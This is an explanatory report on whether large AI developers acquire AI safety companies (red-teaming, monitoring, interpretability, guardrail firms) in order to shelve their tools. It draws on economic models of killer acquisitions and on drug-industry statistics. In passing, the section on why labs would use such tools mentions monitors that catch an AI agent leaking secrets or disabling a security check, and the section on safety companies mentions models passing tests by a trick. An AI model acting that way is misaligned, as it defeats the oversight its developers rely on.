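# Do large AI developers buy safety companies to shelve their technology?

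## What shelving means and how it could be recognised

Shelving means owning a technology and neither using it nor letting others use it. An AI safety company is a business whose main product tests, monitors, explains, secures or restrains AI systems. Its most likely buyers are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models, and hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run the largest computing centres and rent them out. The usual explanation for such a purchase is that the buyer wants the product or the people. A more suspicious explanation is that the buyer wants to shelve the technology, because a tool that exposes a model's faults or competes with something the buyer sells may be worth more to the buyer unused.

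Large technology companies have long been accused of buying start-ups to shelve their technology, and several writers have extended the accusation to AI. Siegel Singh (2026), in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, writes that threatened incumbents often buy their rivals and quickly shelve the breakthroughs, and that AI now poses such a threat to dominant firms. Fortune's *Silicon Valley needs to build out, not cash out* (2020) had already argued that the dominant firm in a market will pay more for a start-up than anyone else, perhaps especially if it plans to shut the start-up down.

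In *Coopting Disruption*, the legal scholars Lemley and Wansley (2024) give a broader account. They argue that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft use money and access to scarce resources to influence promising start-ups, and buy those that become a threat. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted as *How Big Tech Is Killing Innovation*, they say the buyer might then shut the technology down or divert the start-up's people and assets to its own projects. *Coopting Disruption* emphasises diversion. One of their AI examples is DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. DeepMind went on to develop Gemini, Google's main AI model, so its technology was not shelved, whatever the purchase's effect on competition. Kazimirov, a research fellow at the American Antitrust Institute, applies their idea in a working paper on the looser deals between large technology companies and developers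 of AI models.

All of this concerns start-ups or AI start-ups in general. No named person appears to have accused a buyer of shelving an AI safety company's work. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of the safety company Apollo Research, warns of a different danger, which it calls "getting pulled sideways". A company starts by selling safety tests to labs, finds that the labs will pay more for capability tests or training environments, and drifts towards those. The post does not include purchase by a lab in its list of limitations.

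### What safety companies own

What a buyer could shelve depends on the company's assets. Red-teaming and evaluation companies attack a model, or set it tasks, to find out what it can do and where it fails. Irregular, for example, builds AI evaluations related to computer security. Such a company's assets are its test tasks, the software that runs them, records of how earlier models behaved, and staff who can write tests that a model won't pass by a trick. Many of the tasks are useful only while they stay secret, because developers can train models on public tests.

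Monitoring companies watch AI systems at work and flag or stop actions the systems should not take. Apollo Research builds monitoring products for AI agents that write code. Customers' data matter a good deal in this business. One argument in the Apollo post for selling safety products at all is that sales give researchers access to real failures on a scale they would otherwise struggle to see.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings explain its behaviour. Its most valuable asset may be its researchers. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported on talks between OpenAI and Goodfire. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of one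 Goodfire employee, the former OpenAI researcher Nick Cammarata.

The other two kinds are closer to ordinary computer security. Guardrails are filters around a model that block harmful inputs and outputs. HiddenLayer sells them, along with a scanner that checks model files for tampering and a tool for automated red-teaming. Confidential computing protects data and models while a processor is working on them, which ordinary encryption cannot do. Fortanix sells a version built on Nvidia's chips (Fortanix, 2026). The system checks that the hardware and software are what they should be before it releases the keys that unlock the model inside a sealed part of the machine. The customer can run the model but cannot copy it, and the model's owner never sees the customer's data. Like the other companies, Fortanix and HiddenLayer own code and know-how, and both also hold patents.

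A patent lets its owner stop anyone else from making, using or selling an invention for a limited term, normally twenty years from filing, generally without having to use it. In return, the patent has to describe publicly how the invention works. A company can also keep unpatented code, data and know-how from others by not releasing them, and can rely on copyright, trade secrecy and the confidentiality terms in employment contracts if they leak. This is weaker protection, because a rival may write a similar program from scratch, and staff can resign and work on the same problem elsewhere. Shelving unpatented code therefore takes only one company's version of a tool off the market, whereas shelving a broad patent could stop everyone from using the method in the countries where the patent holds.

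Nobody seems to have published a count of how many safety companies hold patents of that sort. HiddenLayer had 25 granted patents as of October 2025, according to the company's own figures in *Securing AI Through Patented Innovation* (Pearcy, 2025). Of these, 14 cover the protection of language models, five the integrity of model files, two monitoring and four encryption. The total had passed 30 by the time of HiddenLayer's *Advancing the Science of AI Security*. Sources disagree about Fortanix. *Fortanix Patents*, by the patent-analytics firm GreyB, lists 20 patents, of which 13 have been granted, while a funding announcement that Intel Capital published in about 2022 claims "over 25". Companies sometimes count applications as patents, which may explain the difference.

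These numbers are small compared with the labs' own. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) attributes 1,083 generative AI patent families to Alphabet, Google's parent. A family is the group of filings that protect one invention in different countries. *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counts 37,808 new generative AI inventions that year, double the figure for 2024. The comparison is rough because granted patents and families are different units and some security patents fall outside generative AI.

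The number of patents a company holds is also a poor guide to their importance, since a single patent can block a market if competitors have no way round it. There is little sign that HiddenLayer's patents block competitors. Cisco sells a competing line of AI defences, built on technology it bought from another start-up, although a patent owner may wait years before suing. Patents also apply only where they are granted. GreyB finds that Fortanix has filed all its patents in the United States, so a buyer could not use them to stop a company from making and selling the same invention in Europe. On this evidence, a safety company with a patent that could block a whole method would be an exception, and shelving the technology of most others would depend on secrecy and the loss of staff.

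### Five outcomes that look alike

When people say that a buyer "killed" a start-up, they may mean any of five things.

| Outcome | Does the buyer use the technology? | Can outsiders still get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shelving | No | No |
| Product closure | Perhaps | Not as a product on sale |
| Foreclosure | Yes | Rivals cannot; other customers perhaps can |
| Acqui-hire | Perhaps; the staff were the purpose of the deal | Depends on what the buyer does with the code and patents |
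| Absorption | Yes, inside its own product | Yes, by buying that product |

Sellers usually hope for absorption, in which the buyer builds their technology into its own products. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, a maker of red-teaming tools and an "AI firewall", in October 2024, and describes the company's work as the core of its Cisco AI Defense product. OpenAI announced similar plans for Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing and securing AI systems. In such cases, the old brand may disappear while the technology reaches more customers than before.

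An acqui-hire is a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. Context.ai had built software that grouped and labelled people's conversations with a model, so that developers could see where the model was failing users. Maginative's *OpenAI Acqui-hires Context.ai Team to Boost Model Evaluation Efforts* describes OpenAI's deal for the team as a way to strengthen its evaluation work. After a deal like this, the product often ends because the people who ran it have other jobs. They may well reuse their ideas in whatever they build next, so it is hard to establish that the technology is unused.

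Outsiders can see that a product has closed from a website notice giving the date the service stops, but the notice does not show whether the buyer's engineers still use the code every day or have deleted it. Closure is compatible with shelving, foreclosure, an acqui-hire or absorption, and most of the confusion in this subject comes from treating it as proof of shelving.

Foreclosure means keeping a technology in use while denying it to rivals. *Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) describes a mild form of it that followed Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick. The European Commission cleared the deal in 2008, judging that Google would probably have no incentive to shut competitors out. Google kept DoubleClick's software in use throughout, but folded its services into its own advertising system, where customers could no longer buy them separately.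 In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising technology. The distinction between foreclosure and shelving matters for AI safety because a lab that forecloses a good monitoring tool still uses it on its own models, whereas a shelved tool is used on no one's.

Access can also end without the buyer refusing anyone. After Meta's 2025 deal with Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, Google and OpenAI stopped using Scale because they feared that Meta would learn their secrets. Google had been Scale's largest client, according to Siegel Singh. A safety company that tests several labs' models could lose the other labs as customers as soon as one of them bought it.

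The Scale deal is what Siegel Singh calls a reverse acqui-hire, in which a large company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. The plainer term licence-and-hire describes it better. Shelving in the strict sense is difficult in such a deal, because the start-up still owns the technology and can go on selling it unless the licence is exclusive. In practice, though, the start-up may have lost everyone who understood the code.

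A killer acquisition is a purchase made to end the target's project and prevent future competition. The term describes the buyer's motive, unlike the five outcomes above, which describe what happened to the technology. A buyer can also shelve technology through neglect, without planning to. Blankertz and colleagues note that some economists and lawyers use "killer acquisition" only for purchases that discontinue a product, while others include any purchase of a competitor that removes pressure on the buyer.

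### What would have to be shown

To call a deal suppression, an accuser would need to establish four things:

1. The technology worked.
2. The buyer had a reason to fear it.
3. The buyer stopped using it and kept it from others.
4. No ordinary reason explains this as well.

A purchase counts as shelving only if the technology worked, which rules out many cases. Start-ups often sell because their product is failing, and a tool built to test one generation of models may be of little use on the next. Published results, paying customers or independent trials would be much stronger evidence that the technology worked than the founders' own claims.

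A buyer might fear a technology because it competes with something the buyer sells or is developing (overlap), or because it produces findings the buyer would rather not have. Internal documents are the best evidence of either motive. A high price is weak evidence, because a buyer who badly wants to use a technology will also pay a lot for it. For example, The Information reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI therefore had an obvious use for interpretability tools. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, also backs Goodfire, so the more natural worry about such a purchase would be foreclosure, meaning that rivals would lose access to the technology.

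A buyer shelves a technology only if it neither uses the technology nor lets others use it. If the buyer's engineers still run the software, the case is closure or foreclosure instead. If the buyer has released the code for anyone to use, or sold the patents to someone who will work with them, it has not shelved the technology, even if it has no interest in using it.

Ruling out ordinary reasons for closing a product is the hardest part, because there are so many. The product may have had too few customers, duplicated something the buyer already had, or cost too much to maintain, or key people may have left. The sideways drift that the Apollo post describes can also end a safety product, even without a buyer. An accuser doesn't have to exclude all of these reasons, only to show that suppression explains the facts clearly better than they do. The date a product closed will rarely show this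 on its own.

Google's purchase of Fitbit, the maker of fitness trackers, is a useful case for trying the test because the suspicion was recorded in advance. In 2020 the European consumer association BEUC asked the European Commission to examine whether the deal was a killer acquisition, and the Commission approved it that December, with conditions. Blankertz and colleagues describe Fitbit's decline after the approval: annual sales fell from 10.8 million devices in 2020 to 6.6 million in 2023, Google launched its own watch in 2022, the founders left, and the web dashboard closed in 2024.

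Fitbit's technology plainly worked, and Google was probably developing a competing watch when it bought the company, which gave it some reason to want Fitbit weaker. But the charge of shelving fails because Google built Fitbit technology into its own watch and went on selling Fitbit devices. It had also promised the Commission to keep Fitbit's data interface open to other companies for ten years. Blankertz and colleagues, who are severe critics of Google, admit that it is hard to say why Google bought Fitbit if it did not mean to develop it. They suggest that Google may have wanted licence income from Samsung, which uses Google's watch software, or may have feared that Apple would buy Fitbit first.

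Critics with several years of sales figures and a public merger decision cannot settle the motive, and an outsider looking at a small AI deal will usually have less evidence. Merger reviews are one of the few times a buyer must explain its plans to an authority, and they are rare. Blankertz and colleagues count four European Commission reviews among more than 250 acquisitions by Google since 2004. Siegel Singh argues that licence-and-hire deals are designed to avoid such scrutiny, though the US Federal Trade Commission has announced an investigation of them. An accusation of shelving may therefore fail the test because it is false, or because the buyer has never disclosed the documents that would prove it.

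## Theory: when buying and shelving would pay

Outsiders rarely know a buyer's motive, but they can work out when shelving would be profitable. Economists have studied this question since the 1960s, usually by modeling an established company, the incumbent, and a start-up or inventor with something new. Most of their models cover products that compete for the same customers. Safety technology often doesn't compete with an AI model, though it may make one more expensive to build and run, so the standard results need adjusting.

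### The replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, proves that a monopolist gains less from an invention that makes its product cheaper to produce than an outside inventor would gain by licensing the same invention to a competitive industry. If the invention would raise the monopolist's profit from P to P′, it is worth only the difference, P′ − P, to the monopolist. The inventor has no earlier profit to lose, and if the cost saving is large, the royalties can add up to the whole of P′. Smaller savings bring smaller royalties, because producers can go back to the old method, but the inventor still gains more than the monopolist. Economists now call this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit merely replaces the old.

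Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its present product and would earn 105 if it also sold a new one. Before development costs, the new product is worth 5 to the incumbent. A start-up that could earn 30 from the same product would gain all 30.

The replacement effect explains why an incumbent might neglect an invention, but not why it would pay for one, because Arrow assumed that nobody else could enter the monopolist's market. The effect also does not hold for every invention. *Allocation of Resources for Invention* deals with cheaper ways of making the same product, and *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking of incentives can reverse for new products. In one of its models, a monopolist has more reason to invent a new product than a newcomer who would have to compete with the old one, provided the new product is better. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey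 of this literature, explains that a company that owns both products can aim them at different customers and earn more from the pair. By this logic, a hyperscaler with a basic safety filter might want to sell a better one as well, at a higher price.

### Pre-emptive patenting

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that the monopolist is safe from competition. In their 1982 model, an incumbent and a newcomer both try to patent a new technology, and whoever spends more wins. The newcomer will spend at most what it could earn competing with the incumbent. The incumbent will spend up to the difference between its profit as a monopolist and its profit as one of two competitors. Competition normally reduces the total profit in a market, so the incumbent would lose more from the newcomer's entry than the newcomer would gain, and can therefore outbid it.

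If an incumbent earns 100 alone and 60 against a newcomer who earns 30, the patent that would let the newcomer enter is worth 40 to the incumbent but only 30 to the newcomer. Economists call this larger incentive the efficiency effect, and it can lead an incumbent to patent something it doesn't want to use. In *Bargaining in Patent Licensing with Inefficient Outcomes*, Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) state that this kind of shelving pays only if the patent costs the incumbent less than the profit it saves by keeping the newcomer out.

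Gilbert acknowledges that the result depends on several assumptions. Whoever spends more must be almost certain to get the patent, and the patent must block every way into the market. The incumbent must face no competition in its existing technology, and a newcomer who wins the patent must be unable to make a deal with the incumbent afterwards.

In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum dropped the assumption that research spending guarantees a discovery. In her model, spending more only improves the odds. If the discovery would make the old technology uncompetitive, the incumbent now invests less than the newcomer, because of Arrow's replacement effect. Gilbert accepts this but finds that the incumbent can still pre-empt the newcomer when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one. In some of his numerical examples, the incumbent then invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate.

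In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) objected to the ban on deals. If owners can sell their patents, a newcomer who is better at developing the technology always wins the race, and pre-emptive patenting never occurs. One company still ends up with a monopoly, but Salant sees no more reason to expect the incumbent to buy the newcomer's patent than to expect the newcomer to buy the incumbent's. This removes the incumbent's reason to outspend the newcomer on research. Salant's argument does not address what an incumbent would do with a patent it bought.

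### The killer-acquisition model

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) combines the replacement and efficiency effects in a model and tests it on drug projects. In the model, an incumbent first decides whether to buy a start-up whose project is unfinished. Whoever then owns the project decides whether to pay to finish it. Finally, the project succeeds or fails, and the companies compete for customers.

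Suppose again that the incumbent earns 100 alone and 60 against the start-up. The start-up must spend 10 to finish its product and would then earn 30, leaving it with 20. If the incumbent buys the start-up and develops the product itself, it earns 105, or 95 after the same development cost.

| What happens | Incumbent ends with | Start-up's owners end with |
|---|---|---|
| No sale; the start-up competes | 60 | 20 |
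| Incumbent buys and develops | 95 minus the price | The price |
| Incumbent buys and shelves | 100 minus the price | The price |

Once it owns the project, the incumbent does better by shelving it (100) than by developing it (95). Shelving leaves it 40 better off than competition would, so it will pay up to 40. The start-up's owners will accept anything above 20. Any price between 20 and 40 therefore suits both sides, but customers lose the choice they would have had between two sellers.

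The result depends heavily on the cost of development. If finishing the product cost only 3, the incumbent would finish it, since 102 is more than 100. If it cost 35, the start-up would give up on its own, so the incumbent would have no need to buy it. In this example, a killer acquisition makes sense only when the cost lies between 5 and 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that killer acquisitions would never happen if development cost nothing. An incumbent would therefore have little reason of this kind to shelve a finished program that costs nothing to keep on sale, though most AI safety tools need continual work to keep up with new models.

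Real projects may also fail, and an abandoned one may still be worth something as scrap. Let p be the start-up's chance of success, q the incumbent's, k the development cost and L the value of the abandoned project. With the profits above, an acquisition that ends the project requires three things:

- The start-up would carry on by itself: 30p − k ≥ L.
- The incumbent would stop: 5q − k < L.
- The profit that the incumbent protects covers the extra value of the project in the start-up's hands: 40p ≥ 30p − k − L.

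If the start-up has a 60% chance of success, k is 10 and L is zero, the start-up expects to make 8 and the incumbent expects to lose 24, so any price between 8 and 24 would still benefit both. The incumbent would shelve the project even if it were certain to succeed with it, because development would cost 10 and bring in only 5.

In the model, an incumbent has no reason to kill a project that doesn't overlap with its own products. If several incumbents could buy a start-up just to shelve its project, the one with the most similar product has the strongest motive. Existing competition weakens that motive, because a new product then takes customers from many sellers and each loses less. The motive also weakens as the incumbent's own patent nears its end, because cheap copies will soon destroy the profits the purchase was meant to protect.

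Whether an incumbent shelves a product also depends on how good the product is. In the worked example, the incumbent would develop the product if doing so raised its earnings above 110. In *Acquisitions for Sleep*, Norbäck, Olofsson and Persson (2020) reach a similar conclusion about inventions that cut production costs. In their model, several incumbents can bid, and the buyer must pay to put the invention to use. Incumbents buy and shelve only minor inventions. The inventor of a moderately good one earns more by entering the market than any incumbent would pay to prevent it, and incumbents buy the best inventions to use them. Stricter patent law makes shelving rarer in this model because it raises the inventor's profit from entering but doesn't directly benefit a buyer who shelves the invention. These results offer little support for the idea that incumbents buy breakthroughs to shelve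 them, though they may not apply to a safety tool that adds to its user's costs.

The start-up can also prevent shelving by licensing its technology to another company before it negotiates, because the buyer can then no longer take the technology out of use. Tauman and colleagues show that an inventor may want to do this just to get a better price. In a version of their model with a simple demand curve, an inventor who goes straight to the incumbent and fails to agree would then sell two licences. An inventor who had already sold one would sell three more if talks failed, leaving the incumbent with four competitors instead of two, so the incumbent has more reason to settle. Their closest real example is the coffee-pod company Keurig, which sold four licences before Green Mountain Coffee Roasters completed its takeover in 2006. Green Mountain then bought the four licensees as well.

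Some patents go unused for reasons unrelated to competition. *Sleeping Patents and Compulsory Licensing* treats an unused patent as an option, a right to invest later. When both the technology and the market are uncertain, a company may sensibly patent now and wait, even if it has no rival to block.

### Technology that raises every developer's costs

The killer-acquisition model depends on overlap between the target's product and the buyer's. An interpretability tool or a better test for dangerous behaviour does not take customers from a company that sells AI models, so a lab would need some other reason to shelve it.

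The most obvious reason to shelve a safety tool is to avoid the expense and disruption of using it. A monitor that checks everything an AI agent does uses computing power, slows the agent down and sometimes stops harmless work. Once a good monitor exists, regulators may come to expect developers to use it, and a court may ask why a company whose AI caused harm didn't. In many US states, people who sue over a product's design have to show that a reasonable safer design was possible, which is easier if someone already sells one. A safety tool may also produce findings that a developer would prefer its customers and regulators not to see.

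*On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in the MATS research training programme, suggests related reasons why labs might withhold their own research. Managers who think a new technique is too expensive to use may prefer to keep it private, because publishing it would invite criticism for not using it. A lab also looks bad if it draws attention to a problem it can't solve. The post presents these motives as speculation and suggests that innocent reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished work. But a lab that would hide its own technique to avoid criticism could have the same reason to buy and shelve someone else's.

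Suppose that shelving a tool would save each lab 15, and that buying the start-up that makes it would cost at least 20. A lab that buys the start-up alone loses at least 5. Two labs that buy it together save 30 between them, so at the lowest price they gain 10. But they would be taking a legal risk, because competition law can treat a joint plan to hold back technology as a conspiracy. The US government brought that charge against car makers in 1969 over pollution controls.

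The labs would also have trouble agreeing on who pays. If there are three labs, any two can cover the price and the third saves 15 without paying, so each would rather leave the purchase to the other two. Cunningham and colleagues find the same temptation among incumbents who all want a competitor gone. They compare it to the "volunteer's dilemma", in which everyone hopes somebody else will take on a task that benefits the whole group. In their model, a purchase still becomes more likely as the number of possible buyers grows. That result hardly applies to this example, because in their model a single buyer's own savings justify the price, while here each lab would save less than the price. But savings may be unequal. If the biggest lab would save 25, it could profitably buy the start-up alone, even though its rivals would benefit too.

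The labs make these savings only if nobody else makes an equivalent tool. If a substitute may appear soon, each lab's expected saving is 15 multiplied by the chance that none appears.

| Chance of a substitute | Expected saving per lab | Two labs' joint gain after paying 20 | Labs needed to cover the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 3 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 in 2 | 7.5 | −5 | 3 |
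| 4 in 5 | 3 | −14 | 7 |

The start-up might accept a lower price if it expected competition from the substitute, which would offset some of this. But a purchase can also encourage substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the prospect of selling to an incumbent may lead people to start more projects, and a lab that paid well for a tool it didn't want could soon be offered others. Even if a substitute is sure to arrive, the labs have some reason to buy if it is years away, since they avoid the costs until then.

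Unwelcome findings can be an exception to the problem of who pays, because they often concern one company. If a tester is about to show that a lab's new model is dangerous, publication would hurt that lab and might even benefit its rivals. If publication would cost the lab 25, the lab could gain by buying the testing company alone for 20. However, other testers might still find the same fault, and the company's staff would still know what they had found.

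### Why a lab would rather use the technology

The saving of 15 is net of everything the tool would have earned for the lab. If a tool costs 15 to run but brings in 25 through extra sales and avoided losses, shelving it leaves the lab 10 worse off, even if the start-up is free. There are good reasons to expect many safety tools to bring in more than they cost to run.

Customers for AI are often the first customers for safety products. A bank, for example, will hesitate to let an AI agent move money if the bank can't monitor the agent or stop it. *The case for AGI safety products* predicts that businesses will need tools to oversee their AI systems as these take over more of the economy. It suggests computer security as a comparison, a market about 5–10% of the size of the IT market. The post expects broad demand for monitoring in particular, but notes that nobody has yet verified this in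 practice. A reader's comment on the post describes a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the money or performance lost in making an AI system behave as intended. The tax is negative when a safety measure makes the system so much more reliable and controllable that the gains outweigh the losses.

Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, to align AI with human wishes. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the technique made chatbots based on language models possible and helped to make the labs profitable. A lab that had shelved it to avoid the expense would have missed the industry's most successful product.

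Using a safety tool can also reduce liability, because a lab that ran a good monitor can show a court or an insurer that it took care. If the lab buys the monitor and shelves it, it creates a record that it knew about a safer method and chose not to use it. That might well leave it in a worse legal position than if it had never bought the monitor.

Labs also need protection, because they give AI agents access to their code and computers. A tool that catches an agent leaking secrets or disabling a security check is useful to a lab even if no customer pays for it.

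Suppressing an idea is difficult in any case, because safety researchers publish many of their methods and staff often leave after an acquisition. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) cites studies in which employees who arrived through an acquisition left at a higher rate than ordinary recruits, and evidence that those who leave are likely to join a new start-up. A buyer could therefore end up competing with the founders of the company it bought.

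The commercial argument is strongest for tools that solve problems customers already have, such as leaks of private data. It is weaker for a test of whether a future model might deceive its developers, because few customers would pay for one and a bad result could delay a valuable release. Even the Apollo post concedes that some kinds of safety research have no clear business case.

Wanting to use a tool doesn't give a lab a reason to share it. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a lab might keep a technique private to be "the only safe lab", or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. Both are motives for foreclosure. A stronger commercial case for a safety tool makes a buyer less likely to shelve it but gives the buyer more reason to keep it from competitors.

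### Hiring people to keep them from rivals

Benkert and colleagues show how a company might buy a start-up wastefully even when the two do not compete. In their model, either of two rival companies could buy a start-up from an unrelated market, close it and put its staff to work. The staff earn more at the buyer than they did at the start-up if they suit it well, and less if they suit it badly. One company finds the start-up first and doesn't know how well the staff would suit its rival.

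Suppose each rival earns 100 and the start-up earns 20, which is also its price. A badly suited buyer would raise its own profit only to 110, so it pays 20 to gain 10. But if it holds back and the staff turn out to suit its rival well, the rival will hire them and the first company's profit will fall to 75. Buying means a certain loss of 10, while waiting risks a loss of 25. The company should therefore buy if it thinks the chance of a well-suited rival is at least 10/25, or 40%. In general, it buys when that chance is at least

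(start-up's profit + buyer's present profit − buyer's profit after a bad match) ÷ (buyer's present profit − buyer's profit after its rival makes a good match).

Benkert and colleagues call the result talent hoarding. Their opening example of a company bought for its staff is Drop.io, a well-regarded file-sharing service that Facebook bought in 2010. Facebook promptly closed the service and gave its chief executive, Sam Lessin, a new job. The researchers use the example to ask whether such deals are as harmless as they look, but do not claim that Facebook was hoarding talent.

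Hoarding is most likely when one company hears of a promising team before its competitors do. It is less likely if competitors can bid at the same time, or if the start-up can demand a large share of the gains. A dominant company facing a challenger has more reason to hoard than two equal competitors. The motive can be stronger with three competitors than with two, but it disappears when there are very many. A company may not need to buy the whole start-up, because a cheaper part-share that lets it block a sale to a rival can serve the same purpose.

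In this model, companies hoard employees but pass on technology, because they can sell or license technology but not people. A buyer with little use for a tool can sell it to a rival that will do more with it, and both come out ahead. The chance to resell the technology makes hoarding employees more common, since the proceeds help pay for them. But the model assumes that selling the technology would raise the two companies' combined profit. If both would be better off without a safety tool, neither gains from passing it on, and the model gives no reason to think the buyer won't shelve it.

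### When each prediction holds

| Prediction | Holds when | Weakens when |
|---|---|---|
| An incumbent neglects an invention | The invention would replace large existing profits and nobody else can enter the market | A new product can sell alongside the old one |
| An incumbent patents an invention to keep rivals out | One patent blocks the market and the incumbent can be sure of getting it | Discovery is uncertain or owners can sell their patents |
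| An incumbent buys a competing project to end it | Overlap is high, competitors are few, and finishing the project costs more than it would add to the buyer's profit | The project is much better than existing products or others already hold licences |
| Labs bury a tool that raises their costs | One lab's saving exceeds the price, or several labs can act together | Substitutes are likely or the tool pays for itself |
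| A company hoards a start-up's staff | It finds them first and a rival would probably use them better | Several buyers bid at once or the start-up can hold out for a high price |

Safety companies differ in which of these conditions they meet. Guardrail makers fit the killer-acquisition model best, because hyperscalers such as Amazon and Microsoft sell their own guardrails, but the number of competing suppliers limits how much of its own business a buyer could protect by removing one. Evaluation companies seldom compete with their customers' main products, so a lab that wanted to silence one would more plausibly be worried about its findings. Interpretability companies seem likely targets for talent hoarding, because their value lies largely in a few researchers. But Goodfire, the best-known of them, has already attracted both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is a poor example of a team that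 one buyer discovered before the others.

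## Statistics: how often acquired projects are ended

Economic models can show when a buyer would profit from ending a project, but not how often buyers do it. The best figures come from the drug industry, where researchers can follow a project from one owner to the next. Several teams have counted the software products that disappear after a large technology company buys them. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for AI safety companies.

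### What the drug study measured

Cunningham and colleagues tested their killer-acquisition model on drugs that companies began developing between 1989 and 2010. They used Pharmaprojects, a database that tracks each drug candidate regardless of who owns it and lists 35,712 projects from that period. Their main analysis uses the 16,015 projects that showed some activity after they began, and they report consistent results for the larger set. About 22% of the projects in the main sample changed owners when another company bought the developer.

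The study's main distinction is whether the buyer overlaps with the project, meaning that the buyer already has a drug, on the market or in development, that treats the same condition by the same biological mechanism. For example, two drugs that lower blood pressure by blocking calcium channels overlap, but a calcium channel blocker and a diuretic do not. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects went to an overlapping buyer.

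Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a drug, and only 14% of the projects have a reported end. The researchers therefore checked whether the database recorded any development activity each year, such as a new patent application or clinical trial. They treated a lack of activity as a sign that the owner had stopped development. They then compared activity after purchases by overlapping and non-overlapping buyers, adjusting for lasting differences between drugs and for the usual pace of development at each age.

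In an average year, 19.9% of projects showed activity. The adjusted rate was 17.5% after a purchase by a non-overlapping buyer and 13.4% after a purchase by an overlapping one. The study's best-known figure, 23.4%, is this difference of 4.1 percentage points divided by 17.5. Projects bought by overlapping buyers were therefore about a quarter less likely to show activity in a given year, but the figure is not the share of projects that those buyers ended. Before the purchases, the two groups had similar rates of activity.

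The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 1.9 points, so the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.4 and 7.8 points.

Other results fit the theory better than would be expected by chance. The difference was 6.5 points in markets with few competing drugs, while more crowded markets showed no significant fall. The fall was concentrated among buyers whose own patents had more than five years left, although this result relies on a small sample and depends on the choice of statistical controls. Overlap made a purchase almost four times as likely when the researchers compared real buyers with randomly chosen companies, but the effect was much smaller when the comparison companies were similar in size to the buyers.

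### Where the 5.3% to 7.4% comes from

The study estimates how many killer acquisitions would be needed to explain the difference between the two groups of buyers, but it does not identify individual ones.

They assume that overlapping purchases are of two kinds. After a killer acquisition, the project never shows activity again. After any other overlapping purchase, it progresses at the same 17.5% rate as under a non-overlapping buyer. If n is the share of killer acquisitions among overlapping purchases, then

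13.4% = n × 0% + (1 − n) × 17.5%

which gives n = 23.4%. Overlapping purchases make up 22.7% of the total, and 23.4% of 22.7% is 5.3%. With about 856 acquisitions a year, that comes to roughly 46 killer acquisitions annually. The higher figure assumes that the other overlapping projects would have progressed at 19.9%, the rate for drugs that nobody bought. In that case n is about 33%, and killer acquisitions are 7.4% of the total, or 63 a year.

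Cunningham and colleagues call this range conservative. If some killed projects still showed a little activity, or if overlapping buyers were better than others at developing drugs, it would take more killer acquisitions to produce the same difference. But they also give a minimum of 3.4% of acquisitions, or 29 a year. They get this by multiplying the 22.7% by 14.9 points, which is how much more likely overlapping projects were than others never to show activity again after the purchase. The difference behind the higher range is also statistically uncertain. A true difference of 0.4 points would put the share at about 0.5%, and one of 7.8 points at about 10%. "A few per cent" is therefore a safer summary than "5.3% to 7.4%".

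These are shares of all drug acquisitions, most of which involved no overlap and were therefore assumed to involve no killing. The same calculation for overlapping acquisitions alone gives 23% to 33%, which is the more relevant figure for a deal between direct competitors.

Even among acquired projects without overlap, about 71% showed no activity after the purchase. This helps explain why the estimated loss of drugs is smaller than the number of killer acquisitions. The researchers calculate that if the law had prevented all overlapping purchases, about 13 more projects a year would have continued in development, a rise of 4.3%.

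### Deals just below the review threshold

Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the US authorities beforehand. For most purchases of drug start-ups, the threshold was $200 million in 2000 and has been adjusted every year since. Cunningham and colleagues looked at deals within 5% of the threshold. Purchases by overlapping buyers bunched just below it, while other purchases did not.

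Owners eventually discontinued 94.6% of the drugs bought just below the threshold and 83.3% of those bought just above it. In the first group, 1.8% reached the market, compared with 9.1% in the second. A slightly lower price is unlikely to explain these differences, because the researchers found no significant difference around an invented threshold of $150 million.

The bunching is good evidence that overlapping buyers wanted to avoid a review, but weaker evidence that they meant to end the projects, because a buyer that planned to finish the new drug and then charge more for both drugs would have the same reason to stay below the threshold. The figures on discontinued and launched drugs also cover every deal near the threshold, including those without overlap.

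### Other reasons for ending a drug project

An overlapping buyer might stop work on a drug for reasons that have nothing to do with competition. The researchers tested five.

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer keeps only the best of several projects | Look only at companies with a single drug | The fall was larger, at 12.1 points |
| The buyer delays the project but does not end it | Leave out projects that never showed activity again | The difference between buyers disappeared, so permanent endings account for it |
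| The buyer salvages the technology for other drugs | Compare the chemistry of the buyer's later drugs with the acquired drug, and count citations of the acquired patents | Neither similarity nor citations increased |
| The buyer wants the inventors | Follow them through patent records | Only 22% moved to the buyer, and their patenting fell by about 30% |
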